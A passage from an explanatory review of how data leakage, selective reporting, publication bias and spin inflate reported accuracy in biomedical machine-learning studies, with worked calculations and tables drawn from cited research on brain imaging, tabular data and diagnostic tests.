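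Random splits also ignore time, so a model may learn from patients seen in 2024 and be tested on patients seen in 2020, although treatments, equipment and recording habits changed in between. Roth compared random splits with chronological ones on 14 datasets with real dates, keeping the training sets the same size. Random splitting raised the AUC by 0.023 on average, but only 57% of the datasets showed an increase. The largest effect, 0.12 for credit-card fraud, came from a sample of 20,000 records and shrank to 0.013 on the full dataset. Roth's examples also include electricity markets and road safety but no patient records, so the results are weak evidence about medicine.

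Hospitals use different machines and see different kinds of patients. If most patients in a dataset come from one hospital and most controls from another, a model can do well by recognising the hospital. A random split hides this because it puts data from both hospitals in both the training and test sets. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study by Zech and colleagues, in which models trained to recognise pneumonia on one hospital's X-rays did not generalise to another's because the two hospitals produced their images slightly differently.

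### How large the effects are

Published examples of leakage tend to be the dramatic ones. Controlled experiments give a fairer estimate of its effect because researchers can run the same analysis with and without a particular mistake.

Rosenblatt and colleagues did this with brain connectivity, the degree to which activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. Their scans covered 268 regions, or 35,778 pairs, and the models used the 5% of pairs chosen in the selection step. The models predicted age, attention problems and scores on a reasoning test. Rosenblatt and colleagues measured performance by *r*, the correlation between predicted and actual values, which is 0 for useless predictions and 1 for perfect ones. The table gives results for one dataset of roughly 400 to 600 young people. The first row gives *r* for the correct analysis, and each of the other rows gives the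 change in *r* from a single mistake.

| | Attention problems | Reasoning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leakage | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Features chosen on all the data | +0.47 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| 20% of people duplicated | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
| Relatives split between training and test sets | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Background variables adjusted for on all the data | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

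Choosing features on all the data made a model that could not predict attention problems appear to predict them reasonably well. It hardly changed the results for predicting age, where the real signal was strong. Leakage therefore inflates results most where the real signal is weak, as in recognizing depression from brain structure, where none of 49 competing teams exceeded 65% accuracy.

Adjusting for background variables using all the data, including the test data, made the results look worse, so leakage doesn't always inflate performance. Whether relatives were split between the training and test data made little difference, partly because 471 of the 605 participants had no relatives in the dataset. When Rosenblatt and colleagues repeated this test on 563 pairs of twins from a larger study, the inflation was still only 0.02 to 0.04.

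Two studies ran similar experiments on tabular data. Roth used 2,047 datasets from public collections, with a median of 1,901 cases and 18 features. Sharma used six public datasets and two artificial ones. The table shows the average inflation in AUC points.

| Mistake | Roth | Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling features on all the data | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Filling in missing values on all the data | – | −0.1 |
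| Selecting features on all the data | +0.1 with few features, +1.8 with more than one per ten rows | +1.9 |
| Target encoding on all the data | +2.1 | +2.4 |
| Copying test cases into the training set | +1.3 to +2.6 (10% duplication) | +1.5 (20% of test cases) |

The two studies agree well, but some of Sharma's figures depend on how the experiment was set up. Sharma added random features so that the selection step could choose irrelevant ones. On half of the datasets, the AUC was already above 0.98, so leakage could barely raise it. The effects also depend on the algorithm. Copied test cases raised the AUC by 2.6 points for random forests, which combine many decision trees and can memorise individual cases, but by 0.7 points for logistic regression.

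Roth's largest effects for typical datasets come from selecting results by test score, which Roth counts as leakage but is really model-selection bias. Picking the best of ten models raised the AUC by 4.0 points, and reporting the best of ten random seeds raised it by 4.5. The figure for seeds is doubtful, because a second experiment in the same paper found 1.6 points for random forests and none for logistic regression, which gives the same result with every seed. The figure for models includes some real differences in quality, because Roth compared the best model with one picked at random. With 100,000 rows, where luck hardly matters, the gap was still 3.5 points.

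### Why scaling hardly matters but selection does

Scaling a feature means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that features such as blood pressure and age have similar ranges. If the analyst calculates the mean on all the data, the test patients shift it slightly, but this shifts the values of patients and controls by the same amount, and the calculation doesn't use their diagnoses. Random forests use only the order of the values, which scaling doesn't change. Feature selection and target encoding on all the data, however, use the test patients' diagnoses, and a duplicated record can put both a test patient's measurements and diagnosis into the training set.

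Even steps that ignore the diagnoses can cause bias. Sharma cites work by Moscovich and Rosset showing that removing features with little variation, or merging rare categories, can bias cross-validation in either direction. Doing these steps inside the training part takes almost no extra effort, so there is little reason to rely on the bias being small.

The small effects in tabular data may not carry over to much of biomedicine, because the harm from feature selection depends on the numbers of features and patients. With 18 features of pure noise and 1,901 rows, the strongest correlation with the outcome would be about 0.05. With 35,778 independent noise features and 500 people it would be about 0.2, and in the example with 6,000 features and 60 people it is almost 0.5. Roth classifies data as high-dimensional starting at one feature per ten rows. The largest acoustic feature sets in ADReSS,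 the dementia speech challenge, have more than 50 features per training participant.

Images add the problem of many records per patient. Roth tested this kind of dependence on one dataset of clicks on advertisements, where ignoring the groups added 1 point. Roth left images and medical records as an open question. The slices of a brain scan resemble one another far more than clicks on the same advertisement do, and neural networks can memorise more than the algorithms in either study. The reported inflation of 29% to 55% is therefore compatible with the small numbers in the table.

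### Leakage that fades with more patients

Leakage through feature selection shrinks as the sample grows, because it depends on chance correlations, which are proportional to 1/√*n*. Rosenblatt and colleagues found the least inflation from this mistake in their largest dataset, which had almost 8,000 children. The small effect of scaling also shrinks, and in Roth's experiment it fell from 0.5 AUC points with 50 rows to zero with 500.

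Roth also found that inflation from oversampling fell from 24.7 points with 50 rows to 6.9 with 2,000. It is unclear how much of this inflation is leakage, because Roth says in one place that the oversampling came before the split and in another that the copies stayed within the training set.

Whether a larger dataset reduces the inflation from duplicated patients depends on the model. Suppose a classifier copies the diagnosis of the most similar training case, its true accuracy is 70%, and 20% of the test patients also appear in the training set. It will get all the duplicated patients right and 70% of the others, so it will score 76% however large the dataset is. In a model that smooths over many cases, such as logistic regression, each copy has less influence as the training set grows. The same reasoning applies when slices from one patient appear in both the training and test sets, and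 adding more patients whose slices are split this way does not remove the overlap.

Predictors recorded after the diagnosis, and differences between hospitals that correlate with the diagnosis, inflate accuracy even in large samples, and this inflation does not shrink as the sample grows. Leakage can make small studies report higher accuracies than large ones only if its effect shrinks with sample size. If every study in a field used the same illegitimate predictor, reported accuracies would be high at every sample size.

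Roth concludes instead, from a statistical model of seven of the experiments, that dataset size explains almost none of the differences in leakage. But that model compares datasets that also differ in many other ways. Roth isolated sample size better in a separate experiment, which drew samples of different sizes from the same datasets, and several effects fell steeply as the samples grew.

### Monitoring known patients

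*Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation* distinguishes record-wise splits, which can put one person's records in both the training and test data, from subject-wise splits, which keep each person's records together. A record-wise split is leakage when the tool will diagnose people whose records are not in the training data. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, base this on the general rule that the test data should relate to the training data in the same way as the patients on whom doctors will use the tool.

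The same rule can permit one person's records in both the training and test data. A watch might record a patient's movements for a month while a nurse rates the symptoms, and then estimate the symptoms on its own. The watch will have the patient's earlier records whenever it makes a prediction, so using them is legitimate. Kapoor and Narayanan also allow this when the claim concerns data with the same kind of dependence. A subject-wise split would measure how well the watch works on a new patient, and could underestimate its accuracy for the patient who wears it.

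Even then, a random record-wise split is wrong, because it lets the model use Wednesday's rating to estimate Tuesday's. A fair test trains on each patient's first month, tests on later months, and compares the model with a rule that repeats each patient's usual rating. If symptoms hardly change, that rule will be very accurate, and the watch is useful only if it does better.

In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*, Little and colleagues (2017) respond to Saeb and colleagues. They agree that complex models can exploit a link between identity and diagnosis, but Little calls this "an important problem that subject-wise cross-validation does not fix". A subject-wise split makes the accuracy estimate more realistic but does not improve the model, which may still have learned to recognise its training subjects instead of the disease.

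### A model that recognises the scanner

Suppose a study scans its patients at a memory clinic and its healthy volunteers at a university. Each scanner leaves traces in its images, so a classifier can score well by recognising the scanner. Under a narrow definition this is not leakage, because no information has passed from the test set to the training set and a new patient's scan would also contain scanner traces.

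But a machine's traces in the scans help a classifier only if they carry information about the diagnosis. If a clinic scans everyone on the same machine, the traces carry none, and a classifier that relies on them would give everybody the same answer and do no better than chance. The link between machine and diagnosis exists only because of how the researchers collected the data, so relying on it is leakage by the definitions of both Kaufman and colleagues and Kapoor and Narayanan.

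If a hospital really does send its sickest patients to one particular scanner, the link between scanner and illness exists in practice, and the measured accuracy may be right for that hospital but wrong for every other. Kapoor and Narayanan treat this as a failure to generalise to another population, separate from leakage. Whether a predictor counts as leakage can therefore depend on the model's stated purpose.

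Holding out one site at a time can reveal such a model if every site has both patients and controls. If all the patients come from one site and all the controls from another, holding out either site leaves only patients or only controls to train on. No analysis of those data alone can separate the effect of the disease from that of the scanner. Statistical correction for site differences is not a safe solution either. In experiments by Rosenblatt and colleagues, applying the correction to all the data changed *r* by at most 0.01, but they expect a large effect where patients and controls were scanned at different sites.

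### Preventing and detecting leakage

Researchers can prevent most leakage by splitting the data first and then using only the training part for every step that learns from the data, including scaling, feature selection, oversampling and tuning. They should keep all records from one person in the same part. If they make claims about future patients or other hospitals, they should test the model on data from a later period or another site.

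Standard software can repeat the preprocessing inside each fold, but it can't keep a patient's records together unless the data include patient identifiers. Roth notes that most public benchmark datasets are published without them. In the brain-tumour audit, 87% of the test images in one dataset could not be traced to a patient. Publishing an anonymous patient number with every image would solve this with little effort.

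Korkmaz's bioLeak, an R package, automates many of these precautions. It can split data by patient, laboratory batch, study or date, and it refits the preprocessing in each fold. It can also check a finished analysis for near-duplicate records, for batches unevenly spread across the folds and for predictors that predict the outcome suspiciously well on their own. In a case study on gene activity data from several studies, the AUC was 0.79 with a leaky pipeline and 0.61 with one that guarded against leakage.

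These checks can miss weak leaks, and they can flag models that have no leak. One check shuffles the diagnoses to test whether the model performs better than chance. It detected most of the planted leaks in simulations without any real signal, but a good model without leakage would also beat chance, so the check can't distinguish leakage from real signal. Similarly, a predictor may be suspiciously good because it leaks or because it is an excellent test for the disease.

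Checklists are meant to catch problems that software can't detect. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a "model info sheet" with 21 questions, in which authors must argue that each type of leakage is absent, for example by justifying every predictor. REFORMS, a checklist that they and 17 other researchers published in 2024, covers machine-learning studies more broadly. Its 32 questions are divided into eight parts, including one part on leakage.

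Authors can give wrong answers on a checklist, and verifying the answers requires the code and the data. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in four prominent studies that predicted civil wars, and reading the papers would not have revealed any of the errors. Medical data are often harder to obtain. Rosenblatt and colleagues note that access to brain scans often requires a formal application, so many reviewers will have to trust the answers without checking them.

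## Selective reporting and publication bias

A study that avoids leakage and tests a single pipeline on held-out patients can still mislead readers if a weaker result would not have been published. Authors may leave weaker results out of a paper or shelve the whole study, or a journal may reject it.

Who could find a missing result depends on the stage at which it went missing. Readers can sometimes detect a result omitted from a paper, for example when the methods section describes an analysis that the results section does not report. A rejected study has at least reached an editor, and another journal may publish it later. If a team never submits a study, outsiders will have no record of it unless the team registered it in a public database.

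### One team with twenty models, or twenty teams with one

Suppose a team tries 20 models on its 60 patients and reports only the best score. If every model has a true accuracy of 70% and the scores are independent, the reported accuracy averages 81% by the best-of-*k* calculation. The average is the same if 20 teams each test one such model on 60 patients of their own and only the team with the highest score publishes.

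In practice, the 20 teams would probably produce the larger bias, because each team recruits its own patients and so their errors are independent. One team's models all use the same patients, which in the earlier example reduced the best score to 75.5%.

A single team that tries many models can correct for choosing the best one by using nested cross-validation, and a reviewer can ask how many models it tried. When 20 teams each try one model and only the best result is published, the winning team has no selection of its own to correct. It may have followed a registered plan and left nothing out of its paper. Nested cross-validation would not lower its 81% accuracy, because the selection happened between teams. Readers would need to see the other 19 results. Testing the published model on new patients would expose the inflation in either case, but would not show which kind of selection caused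 it.

### A threshold for publication

Publishing only the best of 20 studies is an extreme rule. Suppose instead that a study appears whenever its measured accuracy reaches a threshold *c*. If measured accuracies follow a normal distribution around the true accuracy *p* with standard error *s*, the published ones average

*p* + *s* × φ(*z*) / (1 − Φ(*z*)), where *z* = (*c* − *p*)/*s*.

Here *z* is the distance from the true accuracy to the threshold in standard errors, φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and 1 − Φ(*z*) is the area under the curve to the right of *z*, which is the share of studies that pass. The same formula underlies a regression that corrects published results for such a threshold.

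With 60 patients, a true accuracy of 70% and a threshold of 75%, *z* is 5/5.9, or 0.85. About 20% of studies pass, and φ(*z*) is 0.28, so the published average is 70 + 5.9 × 0.28/0.20, or about 78%. (An exact calculation, which counts only whole patients, gives a pass rate of 24% and an average of 77.5%.) The table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes.

| Patients | Standard error (points) | Share of studies reaching 75% | Average accuracy of those studies |
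|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.4 | 28% | 80.2% |
| 60 | 5.9 | 20% | 78.3% |
| 150 | 3.7 | 9% | 76.7% |
| 600 | 1.9 | 0.4% | 75.6% |

A fixed threshold therefore makes larger published studies report lower accuracies, but it can't realistically describe a whole literature. For every published study with 600 patients, about 265 others of the same size would have to be unpublished. Few teams would spend years recruiting 600 patients and then discard the result because it was 71%. The published average could also never fall below 75%, yet some large studies do report lower accuracies, such as the depression competition, where the best result was 65%. If publication depends on a threshold, the threshold must fall as the sample grows.

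Publishing only statistically significant results inflates reported accuracy most when samples are small and classifiers are weak. With equal groups, a classifier has to score about 63% on 60 patients to be significantly better than chance, but only 54% on 600. If its true accuracy is 70%, selection has little effect even in the small studies, since 89% of them reach significance and these average 71%. If its true accuracy is 55%, only 12% of the 60-patient studies reach significance, and these average 66%. Of the 600-patient studies, 69% reach significance, and these average 56%. Selection alone would then create a ten-point gap between small and large published studies of equally good classifiers.

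Real selection may be less strict than a sharp threshold, and its effect depends on which measure it is based on. Deeks, Macaskill and Irwig, in *By how much does publication bias affect the results of systematic reviews*, simulated studies of an ordinary medical test with a sensitivity and specificity of about 86%. Studies with weak results were less likely to appear, but still could. When they removed half the studies according to the diagnostic odds ratio (the odds of a positive test among people with the disease, divided by the odds among people without it), the average rose only from 86% to 88%. When they removed half according to sensitivity alone and averaged sensitivity and specificity separately, sensitivity rose from 87% to 94% and specificity fell from 86% to 75%.

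### AUCs just above round numbers

Unpublished results are hard to observe, but selective reporting around a threshold should be visible in the published ones. Textbooks and papers often label ranges of the AUC, for example "acceptable" from 0.7, "excellent" from 0.8 and "outstanding" from 0.9. The labels vary between authors and have no scientific basis. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, tested whether researchers nevertheless aim for these thresholds.

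White and colleagues searched more than 19 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and found at least one AUC in 96,986 of them. They collected 306,888 values, of which about 214,000 were estimates and the rest confidence limits. They sorted the estimates into bins 0.01 wide and fitted a smooth curve to the counts. Nobody knows what the distribution would look like if researchers ignored the labels attached to AUC thresholds, but White and colleagues argue it should have no bumps at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

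The researchers found clear excesses just above all three numbers and shortfalls just below them, amounting to thousands of unexpected values. The pattern remained when they kept only the highest AUC from each abstract, and when they used only values from the results sections of abstracts. Rounding doesn't explain the pattern, because they left out values with a single decimal place. They also counted a reported 0.80 as below the threshold, so rounding 0.795 up to 0.80 would have reduced the jump.

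The lower confidence limits included too few values between 0.54 and 0.55 and too many between 0.56 and 0.57. White and colleagues suggest that some researchers regard a limit of 0.55 or less as too close to chance and adjust the analysis until the limit is higher.

Journals could produce the same bumps by rejecting models with an AUC of 0.79 and accepting those with 0.81. White and colleagues looked separately at *PLOS ONE*, which welcomes negative results and does not select for novelty or impact. Values just above 0.8 were again much more common than values just below it, which White and colleagues take as some evidence that the pattern comes from authors more than from journals.

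That seems right, although authors may have prepared some of these papers for more selective journals first. It also doesn't show what the authors did. A team with an AUC of 0.79 may reanalyse its data until it gets 0.81, or it may leave the result unpublished. Either choice creates a shortfall below the threshold. Because the smooth curve is fitted to the same counts, a shortfall on one side looks like an excess on the other. White and colleagues call the pattern "hacking", which covers both reanalysis and reporting only the best of many models. They cite a survey of US statisticians in which 48% said somebody had asked them to stress only the significant findings, and 22% to remove or alter data to support a hypothesis.

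The method can't measure how inflated the AUCs are or identify which papers are affected. An AUC raised from 0.79 to 0.81 is only 0.02 too high, which is small compared with the biases from feature selection or a long search. If every team inflated its AUC by 0.1 regardless of round numbers, the whole distribution would shift but stay smooth, and the method would detect nothing. The SGEM (2025), a medical education site, notes in its appraisal that the study had no comparison group, only the expected smooth curve.

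The 306,888 values also come from every kind of study that reports an AUC, including validations of old models and ordinary regressions. White and colleagues did not relate the bumps to sample size, so their result doesn't show whether the problem is worse in small machine-learning studies. The bumps do show that many authors treat certain values as targets, an assumption the threshold calculation required.

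### Registered studies that never appeared

Registries can be used to count studies that were never published. In *Planned but ever published*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2024) searched ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry of planned and ongoing research, for observational studies meant to develop or validate a prediction model. They found 928 registered between 2000 and March 2022, then looked for the resulting papers until November 2023.

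Only 137 of the 928 studies (15%) had a publication. This understates the eventual rate, because about half of the studies were registered in 2020 or later and many had not had time to finish. Allowing for the time since each study started, White and colleagues estimate that 3% had a publication after two years, 12% after five and about 27% after ten.

A low publication rate is evidence of publication bias only if whether a study is published depends on its result. In the running example, if 27% of the 60-patient studies were published regardless of their results, the average published accuracy would still be 70%. If the 27% with the highest accuracies were published, the average would be 77%, an optimism of seven points. White and colleagues had no results for the unpublished studies, so the publication rate they found does not by itself prove publication bias.

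Many of those studies probably had no results to report. Only 252 of the 928 records (27%) were marked as complete, while 35% were still recruiting and 15% had an unknown status. Some teams planned to build a patient registry first and may never have collected enough data. Lack of funding is another likely reason, since companies sponsored about 5% of these studies, compared with 27% of the registered studies that test treatments and other interventions. The search also excluded preprints and will have missed papers that gave the wrong registration number. But teams that register a study may be more likely to publish it, so the publication rate among unregistered studies could be even lower.

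*Publication and reporting of test accuracy studies* followed 418 registered studies of medical tests whose completion dates had passed at least 18 months earlier, and found that 54% had been published. Comparisons with other research suggest that some of the others were unpublished because they were unfinished. But finished work often goes unpublished too. According to *How should systematic reviewers handle conference abstracts*, only 46% of biomedical studies presented at conferences reach full publication within ten years.

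Better evidence comes from following studies whose results are known. *Publication bias in diagnostic imaging* (2020) tracked accuracy studies presented at a large radiology conference in 2011 and 2012, and found that those with positive conclusions were more likely to be published in full within five years. A similar study of stroke research found no such bias. Research on publication speed weakly supports the radiology result. Korevaar, van Es and colleagues (2016), in *Time to publication among completed diagnostic accuracy studies*, found that studies with higher accuracy were published faster, and *Reporting bias* found a correlation of −0.11 between accuracy and time to publication in imaging research. Both analyses cover only studies that were eventually published.

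Most of this evidence concerns ordinary diagnostic tests. A machine-learning study on a public dataset is far easier to start and abandon than a study that recruits patients, so the share of unpublished results could well be higher. Nobody can count them, because teams rarely register these studies.

### Spin

Even without omitting a result or changing a number, authors can also influence readers through spin, which is reporting that makes findings look better than the study supports. Spin doesn't add to the optimism in accuracy estimates, but it affects which figure readers remember and how much they trust it.

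Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology*, examined 62 studies published in 2019 that used machine learning to predict outcomes such as cancer survival. In 35 of them (56%), the authors used words like "accurate", "superior" or "novel" that the methods and results did not justify. Half of these 35 studies had such words in the abstract. Of the 38 abstracts that gave an AUC or a similar measure, only half included a confidence interval.

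Nineteen studies claimed their models were better than previously published ones, but only one of the 62 tested an older model on the same data. The others compared their own AUC with the one reported in the older paper, which came from different patients. Eleven studies recommended using their models in practice, although none had assessed whether using them would improve decisions.

Dhiman and colleagues also found signs of selective reporting. In 15 studies (24%), the results did not match the analyses described in the methods section. Thirteen of these studies had added analyses, and two had dropped some. Of the latter, one reported only two of its five planned algorithms, and the other reported only the "most robust" of four models. Some abstracts mentioned more models than the paper reported. One abstract referred to 29 models, but no main text covered more than six.

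Two out of 62 may be an undercount, because this check can catch only careless omissions. Authors write the methods section after seeing the results and can leave out the models that failed. *SPIN-PM* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2024), a guide to recognising spin in prediction studies, describes the usual analysis as a funnel in which a team develops several models and reports the one that did best. It concludes that readers can't establish selective reporting objectively without a protocol or registration to compare the paper with. None of the 62 cancer studies had an available protocol.

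### Why funnel plots settle little

Systematic reviewers usually look for publication bias with a funnel plot, which plots each study's result against its precision. If no studies are missing, small studies scatter widely around the average and large ones narrowly, so the points form a symmetrical funnel. Missing small studies with weak results leave a gap on one side. Egger's test, the most common statistical test for this asymmetry, checks whether results become more favourable as the standard error grows.

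Funnel plots work badly for accuracy studies. Reviewers normally plot the logarithm of the diagnostic odds ratio, whose standard error depends on the accuracy itself. Suppose two studies each have 50 patients and 50 controls. If sensitivity and specificity are both 70% in the first, its standard error is 0.44. If both are 90% in the second, its standard error is 0.67, because the calculation depends heavily on the number of misclassified people, which is ten instead of 30. The more accurate study looks less precise although it is the same size, so a funnel plot of such studies can look asymmetrical even when no studies are missing.

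Deeks, Macaskill and Irwig confirmed in *The performance of tests of publication bias and other sample size effects* (2005) that the standard tests give too many false positives when applied to accuracy studies. They proposed replacing the standard error with a measure based on the effective sample size, 4*n*₁*n*₂/(*n*₁ + *n*₂), where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people with and without the disease. A study with 20 patients and 180 controls has an effective sample size of 72, because the extra controls add little precision.

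Results depend heavily on which test for publication bias is used. van Enst, Ochodo and colleagues (2014), in *Investigation of publication bias in meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy*, applied Egger's test and Deeks' test to 92 meta-analyses. In 66% of them, the two tests agreed on whether there was a significant effect, which is no more often than two unrelated tests would agree. In the reviews they examined, authors using Egger's test had reported an effect in 37% of cases, and authors using Deeks' test in 7%.

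Deeks' test avoids the false alarms but often misses real bias. It has little power when accuracy varies between studies for other reasons, which is nearly always the case, and even less when there are few studies. In simulations of treatment trials, *Quantifying the risk of error when interpreting funnel plots* found that Egger's test needed either extreme bias or more than about 50 studies to detect bias even half the time. The accuracy reviews that van Enst and colleagues examined had a median of 13 studies per diagnostic test.

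Reviewers of prediction models still draw strong conclusions from both significant and non-significant results of tests for funnel-plot asymmetry. *Accuracy of AI-assisted diagnostic tools for Schistosoma haematobium*, a review of AI tools for detecting a parasite, got *p* = 0.13 from Deeks' test and concluded that missing studies were unlikely to have skewed its estimates. The test has too little power for a non-significant result to support that conclusion. *Early warning of postoperative recurrence in trigeminal neuralgia*, a review of models that predict whether facial nerve pain will return after surgery, applied Egger's test to AUCs from the models' own training data and treated *p* < 0.001 as confirming publication bias. But overfitting inflates training scores most in small studies, so the funnel plot would be asymmetric even if every team had published.

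This problem affects machine learning more generally. A significant test for asymmetry means that smaller studies report higher accuracies, but it does not identify the cause. Model-selection bias and leakage through feature selection also shrink as the sample grows, so they produce the same asymmetry even when no studies are missing.

Cohen, Zantvoord and colleagues (2021), in *Magnetic resonance imaging for individual prediction of treatment response*, reviewed classifiers that use brain scans to predict whether a treatment for depression will work. Across 22 samples with 957 patients, performance was lower in larger studies (Deeks' test, *p* = 0.044), a possible sign of publication bias. The reviewers then checked the conference abstracts and posters they had excluded for lack of detail, and found accuracies of 73% to 95%, similar to those in the published papers. If journals or authors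 had been withholding weak results at full publication, the abstracts should have reported lower accuracies. The comparison therefore doesn't support the idea that weak results were mainly filtered out at that stage, although teams may have dropped their weakest results before the conference.

Reported accuracy doesn't generally fall as sample size grows in diagnostic research. Van Enst, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2015), in *Small-study effects and time trends in diagnostic test accuracy meta-analyses*, analysed 859 studies from 46 meta-analyses and found no significant link between sample size and the diagnostic odds ratio. In imaging, larger studies reported higher sensitivity. They think it unlikely that this reflects a preference for publishing small studies with poor results. They suggest instead that teams may stop disappointing studies early and publish them anyway, or that some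 large studies may use routine hospital records that exaggerate accuracy. Where accuracy does fall with sample size in machine-learning studies, the explanation should involve something that distinguishes them from other diagnostic studies, such as the number of choices open to the analyst.

### Registration, registered reports and reporting guidelines

If teams register their studies by describing them publicly before starting them, others can count how many are never published and ask for the results. Readers can also detect selective reporting by comparing the analyses in the paper with those in the registered plan. Registration doesn't force anyone to publish, and it exposes selective reporting only if readers make this comparison.

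A registered report goes further and removes the threshold, because the journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before anyone knows the result, as in the example of the lone study with 60 patients.

Both methods suit studies that collect new data. With a public dataset, a team can try many pipelines and then register the one that performed best. Of the 928 registered studies, 74 were already marked as complete at registration. For work on existing data, registration protects against selection only if the team can show that it didn't have access to the diagnoses when it registered.

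Reporting guidelines address omissions within a paper. TRIPOD, published in 2015, is the main guideline for prediction models, and TRIPOD+AI extended it to machine learning in 2024. Under TRIPOD+AI, authors should describe their data, analysis and results in enough detail for readers to judge the model, and say whether a protocol and registration exist. These guidelines can't recover studies that nobody wrote up. In their registry study, White and colleagues raise the possibility that stricter standards have made negative studies harder to publish.

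Uptake of reporting guidelines has been poor. Only five of the 62 cancer studies that Dhiman and colleagues reviewed mentioned one, and two of those five used a guideline meant for cohort studies. The studies predate TRIPOD+AI, so they can't be used to judge its effect, but its predecessor had been available for four years. Andaur Navarro and colleagues add that authors who know the guidelines may still report too little.

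Registration is growing from a very low base. Roughly half of the 928 studies registered over 22 years date from 2020 or later. By comparison, White and colleagues found that a standard search for work related to clinical prediction models returned about 4,200 new publications a week in early 2023. They describe the uptake of registered reports as modest and note that even teams with a protocol sometimes change the analysis in important ways.

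## Why larger studies report lower accuracy

Surveys of brain-imaging research have repeatedly found that studies with larger samples report lower accuracy. This would be expected if small studies overestimate accuracy more than large ones. But small studies may also recruit patients who are easier to classify, in which case their high accuracies could be correct for those patients.

### The pattern in the surveys

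Reported accuracy falls most steeply with sample size in schizophrenia studies. Schnack and Kahn (2016), in *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders*, plotted accuracy against sample size for classifiers that recognise schizophrenia from structural brain scans. The published accuracies ranged from 63% to 97%. Studies with up to about 60 people per group reached 90%, but the highest accuracy declined steadily in larger studies, to below 70% in those with more than 150 per group.

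A fall in the highest reported accuracy as sample size grows is weak evidence by itself. Accuracy varies more among small studies, so their best results would beat those of large studies even if the averages were equal. A correlation across all the studies avoids this problem. *Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis* (Vieira, Gong and colleagues, 2019) reports correlations between sample size and accuracy for established schizophrenia and for first-episode psychosis. Flint and colleagues quote three more from a 2018 analysis by Neuhaus and Popescu.

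| Condition | Source | Correlation of accuracy with sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Established schizophrenia | Vieira and colleagues | −0.41 |
| First-episode psychosis | Vieira and colleagues | −0.59 |
| Schizophrenia | Neuhaus and Popescu | −0.34 |
| Depression | Neuhaus and Popescu | −0.32 |
| ADHD | Neuhaus and Popescu | −0.43 |

A straight-line relation with sample size accounts for between 10% and 35% of the variation in published accuracy (the square of each correlation), so most of the variation has other sources. The correlation for first-episode psychosis excludes one study as an outlier, and would probably be weaker with that study included.

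Mendelson and colleagues collected published results for Alzheimer's disease, 55 for detection and 15 for prognosis. In both groups, studies with larger samples reported lower accuracies. The correlation between sample size and accuracy was stronger for prognosis but statistically significant only for detection, which had more results. They tested only whether the correlation was below zero, which is conservative because without any bias it should be above zero. They call the evidence tentative. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* surveyed 55 autism studies and also found higher accuracies in smaller samples.

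These surveys are not independent. Mendelson and colleagues took their results from a review of about 200 brain-imaging studies by Arbabshirani and colleagues. According to Flint and colleagues, that review noted the same general trend. Varoquaux combined the review with several others in a plot that also shows a decline.

Accuracy does not always fall as sample size grows. It did not fall across the depression studies in one of the reviews that Varoquaux used, though none of those studies was large. In ordinary diagnostic research, van Enst and colleagues found no general link between sample size and accuracy. Recent researchers often repeat the claim that small samples inflate accuracy without testing whether it is true. Walle and Bargshady (2026), in *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, reviewed 25 studies with between 22 and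 15,883 participants. They cite the older brain-imaging work for the claim but do not test it in the studies they reviewed.

### From the pattern to its cause

The argument that optimism causes the decline has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A sound pipeline does not become less accurate, on average, when it has more training patients.
2. Published accuracies fall as samples grow.
3. Selection, overfitting and some kinds of leakage inflate small studies more than large ones.
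4. Therefore these biases explain the fall.

The first premise holds only within one population, and two studies of schizophrenia may have recruited very different people. Average reported accuracy can fall because the overestimate shrinks or because true accuracy drops. The first premise rules out the second cause only if small and large studies have similar patients, measurements and pipelines. The argument must therefore also assume this similarity, which is its most doubtful premise.

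The third premise is well supported, but we can infer only the direction of the effect from it, so its size has to be estimated separately. If the true accuracy for schizophrenia were 70% in every study, a study with 50 patients and 50 controls would have a standard error of 4.6 points, and a result of 90% would be more than four standard errors too high. Even with the wider errors that Varoquaux measured for cross-validation, only about one study in a thousand would reach 90%. Reporting the best of 100 pipelines would raise the reported accuracy by about six points, according to the best-of-*k* formula with a correlation of 0.75 between scores.

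Chance and ordinary selection therefore can't easily turn 70% into 90%. An increase that large could come from choosing features on all the data, as in the earlier example with 6,000 noise measurements, or from a long search guided by the test scores. If optimism explains the whole difference between small and large studies, serious errors like these must have been common in small schizophrenia studies. Vieira and colleagues list leaky feature selection and tuning without nested cross-validation among the likely faults of earlier work, but did not count how often either occurred.

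Some leakage does not shrink with sample size, such as the use of a predictor recorded after the diagnosis. It could produce lower accuracy in larger studies only if small studies had it more often than large ones.

### More varied patients

Schnack and Kahn favour a different explanation. A small study can apply strict criteria and recruit near its own site, so its patients resemble one another. A large study has to relax its criteria or recruit over a wider area. Schizophrenia probably affects the brain differently in different patients, and a classifier trained on a mixed group can rely only on the changes that most of them share. On this view, the small study's accuracy may be correct for patients like its own, but the model will do worse elsewhere. A correction that treated the whole decline in accuracy from small to large studies as optimism would then subtract too much.

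Their model starts from the score that a linear classifier gives each person. Let *d* be the gap between the average scores of patients and controls, divided by the standard deviation of scores within each group. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the accuracy is Φ(*d*/2), where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a value. A *d* of 2 therefore gives an accuracy of 84%.

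Now suppose that the patients form two equal subgroups, which share a fraction *f* of the brain changes that distinguish them from controls. A classifier trained on everyone averages the two patterns. This shrinks the gap between patients and controls to (1 + *f*)/2 of its former size, because part of the averaged pattern does not apply to any given patient. Averaging also cancels some noise, so the spread shrinks to √((1 + *f*)/2) of its former size. Dividing one by the other gives

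new *d* = *d* × √((1 + *f*)/2).

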